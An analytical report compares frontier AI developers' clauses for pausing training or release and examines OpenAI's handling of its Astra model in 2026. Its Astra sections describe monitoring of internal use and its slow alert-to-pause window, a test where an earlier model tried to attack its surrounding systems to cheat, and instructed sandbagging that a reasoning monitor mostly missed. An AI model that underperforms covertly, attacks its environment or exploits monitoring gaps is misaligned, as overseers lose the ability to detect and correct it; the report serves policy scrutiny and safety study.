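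The Emirati company G42's framework, as quoted by METR, requires it to restrict a model's deployment if it can't reach the necessary level of misuse safeguards. If it can't reach the necessary level of security, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities.

Internal use falls between training and release, and companies have been slower to write rules for it. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI requires safeguards for internal use at the High threshold in only one area, cybersecurity. These safeguards against a misaligned model must be in place before "large-scale internal deployment", because a model that could break out of its sandbox or evade monitoring would undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". By November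 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate precautions for all three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at release.

Even after a company halts training, the partly trained model remains on its servers. A thief could still copy it and staff could still use it, unless the company also restricts access or deletes the weights.

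### The clauses compared

The table below covers the current published texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, it uses the wording METR recorded in December 2025. Meta's entry may be out of date, because the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 review listed Meta among the companies that had weakened or voided a pledge to pause.

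| Framework | Trigger | What stops | Test for resuming | Who decides | Can rivals' conduct lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot yet provide | Training of models at least as capable; use of the model itself if interim measures fail | ASL-3 standard in place | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures | No exception in the clause |
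| Anthropic, version 3.4, clear lead | A "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Development and release, as needed | A strong argument that Anthropic has contained catastrophic risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, careful rivals | A "highly capable" model, and strong evidence that all rivals at that level can contain the risk | Development and release, as needed | Anthropic at least matches those rivals' risk reduction | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, if one rival at that level cannot make a strong argument |
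| OpenAI, version 2 | A model reaches Critical | Further development | OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard | OpenAI's leadership; the board can reverse it | Indirectly, by lowering the safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A model reaches a critical level | Release; also high-risk internal use for AI research; further development only if security is inadequate | Acceptable remaining risk and adequate security | "The appropriate governance function" | Yes, in part: matching others' security can suffice |
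| Meta | A model appears to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Development; release already stops at a lower threshold | Adequate mitigations, or a reassessment after finding other barriers to the harm | Not named in the clause | Possibly, through the word "uniquely" |
| Microsoft | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and release | Mitigation practices that meet the risk | Not named in the clause | No exception in the clause |
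| Amazon | A model reaches a critical threshold and safeguards fall short | Release only | Appropriate additional safeguards in place | Not named in the clause | No exception in the clause |
| xAI | Test scores at or above set limits | Release only | Scores below the limits | Not named in the clause | No exception in the clause |

Amazon, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver therefore had no clause that would stop them from training a model, however dangerous it became. METR found no halting condition of either kind in the framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer.

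xAI's rule is the easiest to check. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal test on biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a published test of whether models lie. An outsider with the same questions could repeat the measurement. But the limits are a weak guide to danger. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass the second test, and a model that refused the restricted questions would pass the first even if a skilled attacker could get around its refusals.

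Under its framework, Meta will pause development if a model appears to uniquely enable one of the framework's threat scenarios. During the pause, Meta first tries to reduce the risk to a moderate level, then checks whether anything else would still prevent the catastrophe, such as a step that the model can't help with. If so, Meta adds new scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again, which may place it at a lower threshold. If not, development stays on hold until Meta finds adequate mitigations. Because the pause applies only to a model that uniquely enables a scenario, Meta could argue that its model no longer meets this condition once another company's model could help an attacker just as much.

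### Anthropic's old pause

Version 2.2 of the RSP, in force from May 2025, covered cases where a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not apply at once. In the passages that METR quotes, Anthropic would first adopt an interim measure offering the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers, switching to a less capable model for a dangerous subject, or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.

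Anthropic promised not to train a new model as capable as one it couldn't yet secure. It would monitor new models during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. If a new model became as capable as the unsecured one, Anthropic would pause training until it had "implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and shown that the standard was sufficient for the new model.

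The clause is strong on several of the five parts. It identifies the activity clearly, requires working security as well as a plan for it before the activity can resume, and makes no exception for competition. Anthropic later described its old policy as a commitment to make the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did.

The clause was narrower than the phrase "unconditional pause" suggests, because it required Anthropic to pause training only if security was inadequate. If only the misuse filters had been inadequate, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model from users, but the clause would not have stopped it from training the next one.

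Anthropic could also shorten a pause by changing the security standard. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. In version 2.2, from May 14, 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak was a likelier route to mass misuse than theft, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet without changing the pause clause.

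### What replaced it

Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause in version 3 of its framework because it feared that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Version 3.4 instead has an appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", that describes two scenarios in which Anthropic must delay.

In one scenario, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop another. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends early if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, even if the safety work is unfinished.

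In the other scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of its own. Anthropic must then delay until, as far as it can judge, its overall risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs. This duty would not apply if even one of those competitors could not make the argument.

In a third scenario, a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match the result, but "will not necessarily delay" its models to do so.

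The two delay scenarios don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is where a pause would be most contentious. Anthropic would not be clearly ahead, and not all of its competitors would be careful, so neither duty to delay would apply. Anthropic may also lack the evidence to tell which situation it is in. It concedes that it often won't know enough and will have to use its best judgment. Both duties depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies, so uncertainty about those companies makes a required delay less likely.

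The trigger is narrow as well. Since "highly capable" refers only to the threshold for automated AI research, a model that could help design a new pandemic weapon would not activate either scenario unless it was also an exceptional AI researcher. There are two ways to cross the threshold:

- The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.
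- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If AI systems normally improved ninefold a year through more computing power and better algorithms, they would improve 81-fold a year at the doubled rate.

Anthropic has made the conditions for the second route harder to meet since April. In version 3.1, Anthropic compared the pace of progress only with what it would expect without significant help from AI. By version 3.4, progress also had to be twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Anthropic explained that if AI offset a slowdown from other causes, the overall pace would stay level and progress might never become runaway. That reasoning is sensible for a threshold meant to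 detect runaway progress, but when the threshold is used to trigger a pause, AI could be responsible for most of Anthropic's research progress without the second route's conditions being met.

Version 3.1 also added a sentence saying that, even outside the appendix's scenarios, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Of the five parts, this sentence includes only the activity. It has no trigger and no test for resuming, and Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it and still keep its word. In its changelog, Anthropic summarises the addition as saying it "may consider pausing" and calls that version's changes mostly clarifications.

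### OpenAI's halt clause

When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. The wording is nearly identical for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Among the three leading companies' current clauses, this is the only one that plainly requires a halt to development regardless of where rivals stand.

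The clause requires only that safeguards be "specified", so on its own it would let OpenAI resume as soon as it had written down what adequate safeguards would be, before building any. A second requirement in the framework mostly rules this out. Models at Critical must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. Read together, the two passages mean that OpenAI must stop until it has a standard and can continue only with safeguards that meet it.

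Version 2 contains no such standard. Its appendix of safeguards covers High models, and OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The halt was therefore a default in case a model reached Critical before OpenAI had written the standard. OpenAI itself writes the standard that would end the halt, and could do so quickly.

OpenAI also leaves open what "further development" covers. The phrase could cover only the model that reached Critical, or its successors too. It could include safety training, which changes a model as much as any other training, and it may or may not include using the finished part of the model for internal research. When OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical in September 2026, it reported having paused some of its training, and it had already restarted a large run.

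The first version of the framework, from December 2023, was clearer on one of these points. OpenAI (2023) allowed further development only of models whose risk, after safeguards, was "high" or below, but this rule "should not preclude safety-enhancing development", so researchers could keep working on a dangerous model to make it safer. They could make the model more capable only if OpenAI could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin a critically dangerous task unless someone explicitly told it to.

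Version 1 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called a pause "the last resort (but potentially necessary)". Version 2 drops that phrase but keeps some of the reluctance, saying that the Safety Advisory Group "will strive" to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership can act without the group, although the board may reverse its decision.

### Google DeepMind's conditions for continuing

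The part of Google DeepMind's framework on accepting risk lists the conditions under which a model at a critical level poses an acceptable risk "for further development or deployment". It implies that the company would stop if those conditions weren't met, but doesn't explicitly require it to.

Those conditions differ by activity. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google DeepMind requires misuse safeguards only before external release. For a model that can speed up or automate AI research, it also requires safeguards before "high-risk internal deployment", but not for further development. Security is the only condition that applies to training at either kind of critical level. Since Google DeepMind can accept security that matches what others apply to similar models, poor security across the industry could lower the standard for everyone.

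Google DeepMind made the conditions in its framework firmer in April 2026. Version 3.0, as quoted by METR, introduced them with "if, for example", so meeting them was just one way of showing that a risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 uses only "if". Google DeepMind still doesn't say what happens if a model fails to meet the conditions, how long it would wait, or what it would do with the weights in the meantime.

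Google DeepMind's framework is also vague about who would stop the work. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a 2025 version named three internal councils, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, as examples of bodies that might approve a response plan. A GovAI researcher's commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the current governance section "thin".

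Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from general release for the time being. This shows that Google will hold back a release, the stage for which Google DeepMind's written conditions are fullest, but it is weak evidence of whether the company would ever stop a training run.

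### A rival two months behind

Suppose a company is halfway through training a model and discovers that the model can already do the work of the company's entire research staff at a similar cost. The model has crossed the top threshold for AI research under all three leading frameworks, but the company has not finished the safeguards for a model this capable. Its nearest rival is about two months behind, and the company knows little about the rival's precautions.

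OpenAI would have to halt further development. If it needed three months to specify and build adequate safeguards, its framework would require it to wait, even if the rival overtook it. The rival's progress alone would not justify lowering the required safeguards. OpenAI may do that only after it has "rigorously" confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable protection, and it must still remain more protective than that developer. It is unclear how quickly OpenAI's leadership would declare its new standard complete.

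Google DeepMind could keep training if it judged its security adequate. It recommends RAND's security level 4 for such a model, so a company well below that level would need another justification to continue. The rival's security would be a poor justification, because the rival doesn't yet have a similar model and little is known about its precautions. Google DeepMind would also have to keep the model out of high-risk internal use until it found the remaining risk acceptable. That restriction matters in this case because the obvious temptation is to use the model to develop its successor.

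The scenario of a clear lead would almost certainly not apply to Anthropic, because a rival two months behind will "soon" have such a model. The scenario of careful rivals would not apply either, because Anthropic lacks strong evidence about the other company's safeguards. Anthropic would have to strongly consider a pause, but it could continue training.

Anthropic would still have to publish an analysis within 30 days if it were using the model internally and judged that the model posed significantly greater risks than those it had already analysed in public. If it justified continuing largely by pointing to the risks from other companies' models, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the Risk Report.

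Slightly different information about the rival would change the answer. If Anthropic had strong evidence that the rival, and anyone else close behind, could contain the danger, it would have to delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. If the rival were two years behind, Anthropic would have to delay until it could make a strong argument for safety or no longer believed its lead was significant.

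## OpenAI's Astra model: a stopping clause in use

OpenAI's rule for Critical models, which requires a halt whatever rivals are doing, went untested for more than a year. In August 2026 the company found that it might have to apply the rule to Astra, a model it was still developing. It slowed the work and held back a large training run. On September 3 it released Astra, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. Whether that amounts to halting "further development" depends on when the rule began to apply, what it covered and when OpenAI finished writing the standard for lifting it.

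### From the first warning to release

On the night of August 6, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

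OpenAI paused internal Astra activities that did not yet meet its strengthened security requirements. It also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, and quoted a White House official as saying OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release.

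On August 18, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A "significant number" of Astra workloads (individual computing jobs) also remained paused. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the early evidence about Astra and to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

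OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. The most direct evidence for the rating came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to break through a browser's defenses, on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

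Irregular, an outside security lab, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short of it, but it chose the higher rating.

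### The terms of release

OpenAI released Astra to the general public with its strongest hacking abilities restricted. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the general version could help with defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but would not create exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. OpenAI initially reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for organisations and individuals whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked.

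In OpenAI's tests, the general version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to show that a flaw could be exploited, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced hacking tasks, because the programme covers authorised defensive work and leaves the other safeguards in place.

These restrictions also affect legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that the same abilities could both help defenders fix serious weaknesses and make attackers more effective.

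### The new monitoring requirement

Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools, whatever the purpose.

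Automated detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and any written reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

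The parts of this requirement bind OpenAI to different degrees. The monitoring is mandatory, the speed of the alert is a target, and staff are "expected" to carry out the pause. If the alert and the pause both took the full time, an hour could pass between detection and the pause, and an agent that can break into well-protected systems could do considerable damage in that time.

OpenAI had shortened part of this process by November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops training if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The automatic stop removes the wait for a human decision when monitoring detects internet access, but in other cases someone still has to decide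 to give the order.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for inference, which means running a model rather than training it. This percentage is relative to the monitored inference, not OpenAI's total computing, and it varies widely between jobs. OpenAI also extended similar monitoring to the public version of Astra when it uses tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

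### Whether development halted

The halt clause stops applying once OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. The company's statements from August and September show that it stopped some kinds of work and continued others.

| Activity | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Paused immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Job by job, under new controls |
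| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused for two weeks, including some Astra training | At a smaller scale after the pause |
| A large run for future versions of Astra | Held back for longer | August 28 |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Paused from August 7 | As each job met the requirements |
| Some small experimental training runs | Held back | Still on hold on September 1 |
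| Astra training and evaluations that met the requirements | Continued | Did not stop |
| Public release | Delayed | September 3 |

OpenAI therefore did not halt all development of Astra. It may still have complied with the clause, depending on when the clause took effect and how soon OpenAI met the condition for lifting it.

One possible defense is that the clause never required OpenAI to halt. It applies to a model at the Critical threshold, and until September 1 OpenAI had said only that Astra might have reached it. By that date OpenAI had introduced its new requirements. But on this reading, a company could avoid every halt by delaying the formal finding until its new standard was ready. OpenAI's framework also says that models "forecasted to reach Critical" need additional safeguards during development, which suggests that OpenAI did not mean to wait for certainty before acting.

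The other defense is that the halt applied from August 7 but ended almost immediately. OpenAI already mentioned strengthened security requirements that day, and by August 18 it had "defined and started implementing" them for its research work. If those requirements were the Critical standard, OpenAI could resume any work that met them. This defense fits OpenAI's actions better than the first one does.

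However, outsiders cannot confirm this. In its three statements, OpenAI does not say which requirements make up the Critical standard or when it adopted them. The September 1 statement has a heading on "safeguards required for critical capabilities" and names two dangers they must address, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, but it sets no test for whether the safeguards are good enough. For High models, OpenAI at least published an appendix of example safeguards and required security practices.

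The two-week pause is also weaker evidence about the clause than the pause on non-compliant Astra work. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to make its systems more secure. The incident happened in July, and OpenAI has given neither a start date nor an end date for the pause, so it may have begun before anyone at OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI announced the pause on non-compliant work on August 7 as a response to that finding.

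### The update OpenAI expected to make first

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before Astra reached Critical, but it did not. In its September 1 post announcing the Critical rating, the words "Preparedness Framework" linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2.

OpenAI broke no promise by forecasting wrongly, but the mistake mattered. An update would have been the natural place to set a Critical standard, and outsiders could have examined that standard before OpenAI had a particular model waiting for release. Instead, the company settled its requirements within weeks, while each week of delay held up its most capable model.

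OpenAI promised on August 18 that the rewritten framework would cover safeguards in both training and release. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have published the new version, so its published rules for Critical models are still those from April 2025.

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, is one possible template for the rewrite. Its highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, but neither the description of that tier nor the section on safety mitigations includes a halt. OpenAI writes there that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. If the new Preparedness Framework followed this approach, OpenAI would decide case by case whether to stop, instead of stopping by default. That would be closer to how it handled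 Astra, but it would be a weaker promise than the current one.

### Safeguards during development

OpenAI did a good deal to meet its separate duty to sufficiently minimize the risk from a Critical model during development. It encrypted saved copies of Astra and restricted access to them, isolated risky work from the internet, and monitored all use of the model with tools. It also introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. New Astra models had to pass these tests before staff could use them. OpenAI then restricted their use for a period before making them more widely available as coding agents.

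OpenAI has said less about whether these measures were sufficient. The system card reports that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and that OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient "for Astra's public launch". The card's section on internal deployment lists precautions but reports no such judgment for the development period. Astra may also have been this capable for some time before August 6, since a model acquires an ability before anyone measures it. During that time, OpenAI was not yet monitoring every run with tools.

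OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. The simulation gave models very hard hacking tasks and let them try to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

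Tests of the monitoring were less reassuring. OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." The day after release, the industry analyst Nick Patience described a "real decline" in how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning for misalignment (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

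These results show what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI did not find it hiding its reasoning this way unprompted. But they mean that the case for the safeguards depends heavily on Astra being well behaved, because monitoring might miss a model that misbehaved. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it could not determine how much those abilities would help in practice. OpenAI kept its August promise to involve outside testers but released the model before they had answered this question.

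### Restraint at a price, or a halt that shrank

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the slowdown as the company keeping its word. He wrote in a post that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at Critical and that the company had never before paused development over safety. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reported that the slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

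The best argument for this view is that OpenAI had several easier options. It could have rated Astra High, on the grounds that Irregular had not seen a fully hardened target compromised. It could have tried to use the framework's exception for careless rivals, but it did not rely on that exception in any of its three statements. OpenAI also had reason to fear falling behind, because Anthropic had just said that its own most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

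A partial pause can also serve the clause's purpose, which is to keep development from getting ahead of safeguards. Work that already meets the new requirements does not obviously get ahead of them. Researchers also need access to a dangerous model to make it safer. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, which a complete halt might have prevented.

OpenAI said the slowdown caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give an amount. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million, but that estimate excludes the cost of the pause itself. One measured part of the automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used about 200,000 hours of processor time, roughly equivalent to one chip running for 23 years.

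Critics can point out that OpenAI continued some training even though its framework uses the word "halt". OpenAI also decided for itself when Astra had become Critical, which requirements would apply, which jobs met them and when to restart the large run. It restarted that run four days before confirming the Critical rating and released the model two days after confirming it. Zach Stein-Perlman's complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* about the missing level of assurance applies even more strongly to Critical models, for which OpenAI has published less detail than for High ones.

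Some of the cost may also have come from overdue work. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that keeping close track of what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". If he is right, OpenAI was partly paying for basic precautions it should already have had, and the expense is weaker evidence of its willingness to make sacrifices for the framework. Forlini added that it was hard to judge whether the new measures were adequate before OpenAI had published a full account of the incident.

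The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind these decisions, in July, just before the framework's hardest test. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

On balance, the framework seems to have changed what OpenAI did. As a direct result of the Critical finding, OpenAI paused work, widened monitoring and limited a valuable product. But the record does not show the halt the framework describes, and because OpenAI has not published its standard for Critical, nobody outside the company can tell whether it resumed work at the right time. Publishing that standard in a dated document would answer much of the criticism, even if OpenAI had to withhold details that could help attackers.

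OpenAI does not appear to have replied directly to the charge that it paused where it should have halted, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has accepted part of the reasoning behind the charge. In September he argued that commitments like the Preparedness Framework should be widely mandated and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

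On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed capability thresholds. They wrote that OpenAI's own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. They wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, an area where Astra had done worse than its predecessor. As *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out, they did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

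## Costly precautions when rivals may not take them

Altman and Brockman complained that a pause had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Anthropic had rewritten its framework nine months earlier to deal with the same problem. Precautions take time and money. Filters annoy paying customers, strict security slows researchers down, and a pause lets rivals catch up. If only one company takes these precautions, it may fall behind the others, and the public may be no safer.

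How a company handles costly precautions that rivals may not take depends largely on which kind of risk it agrees to take responsibility for. Absolute risk is the risk its model poses after its safeguards, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk its model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If a dangerous model is already on sale, a second model just like it could have a high absolute risk and a low marginal risk. A company that had promised to keep absolute risk low would have to hold the second model back, while one that looked only at marginal risk could release it.

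### Anthropic's argument of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level. Anthropic dropped that standard in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) because of a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but nobody can safely do so alone.

Anthropic argued that the danger to the public comes from all the leading developers together. If one of them pauses to build safeguards while others go ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research, presumably because much of that research needs the most capable models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough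 to prepare for, and it kept that sentence in version 3.4 in July.

The old commitments had been less firm than they looked. The pause clause in version 2.2 made no exception for competition, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, points to an escape clause in a footnote elsewhere in the policy. In version 1 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

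Before the rewrite, Anthropic's policy started with strong safeguards for future models and let the company lower them if its rivals were careless. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic adds to them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches might often result in the same safeguards if Anthropic had perfect information about its rivals. But Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information. In those cases, the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas the old policy would have kept the strong ones.

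Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had other reasons for it too. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. He also thought that meeting the security standards for much more capable models might have meant pausing for years, and he saw little prospect of sufficient regulation.

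### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic now sets out its precautions in a table. For each threshold, one column summarises what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and another describes what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two columns differ more for some thresholds than for others.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
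|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on more uses, plus policy advice to governments | The same kind of argument for well-funded groups; security roughly at RAND Level 4 | It states no expectation |
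| Misaligned AI systems | Describe abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Automated AI research | Security research, detailed logs, alignment tests, better red-teaming and outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves; security roughly at RAND Level 4 | It expects to "lead the industry" but guarantees no level of safety |

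The forecasts are weakest in the two rows that call for Level 4 security, which is probably the most expensive item in the table.

Williams and Freund write that Security Level 4 on RAND's scale would protect a model's weights against theft by state-level attackers. A state can bribe or threaten employees, tamper with equipment and spend years on a single target, which few criminals can do. ASL-3 security is a lower standard because it does not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or those working under a state's influence.

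The gap matters a great deal for novel weapons. Well-funded groups have the most to gain from a model that replaces a world-leading weapons specialist, and they are also the most likely to steal the weights and so avoid Anthropic's filters. For this row, Anthropic recommends that developers make catastrophe unlikely even if the attackers are well staffed and try to use stolen or modified weights. Under its plan for itself, Anthropic could adopt such security but doesn't commit to it.

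In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold for this row. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced, expert-backed team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The current version lowers the required harm to a level comparable to COVID-19 but raises the required help, because the model must now be able to stand in for the rare specialists. Anthropic did not change what it would do once a model crossed the threshold.

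Anthropic would set the level of security according to the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by each other, so a common agreement could make adequate security cheaper. There is also a marginal-risk argument that Anthropic gains less by securing its model if a spy agency can steal an equally good one from a careless rival. This argument is weakest for the company with the most capable model, since a thief would prefer to steal that one.

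The row on automated research already applies to Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had said some weeks earlier that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Under Anthropic's own recommendation, a developer that meets this threshold should probably have security close to Level 4. In its plan for itself, Anthropic promises "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers but gives no date for reaching that level. Crossing the threshold also satisfies one condition of the two delay scenarios, though both still depend on evidence about rivals.

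### Goals and matching

Anthropic uses its Frontier Safety Roadmap to work towards recommendations that it won't promise to meet. The Roadmap's goals cover security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic wants them to be "ambitious but achievable". All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the Roadmap. The public gets a redacted version, and past versions stay online so readers can see whether Anthropic has made a goal easier.

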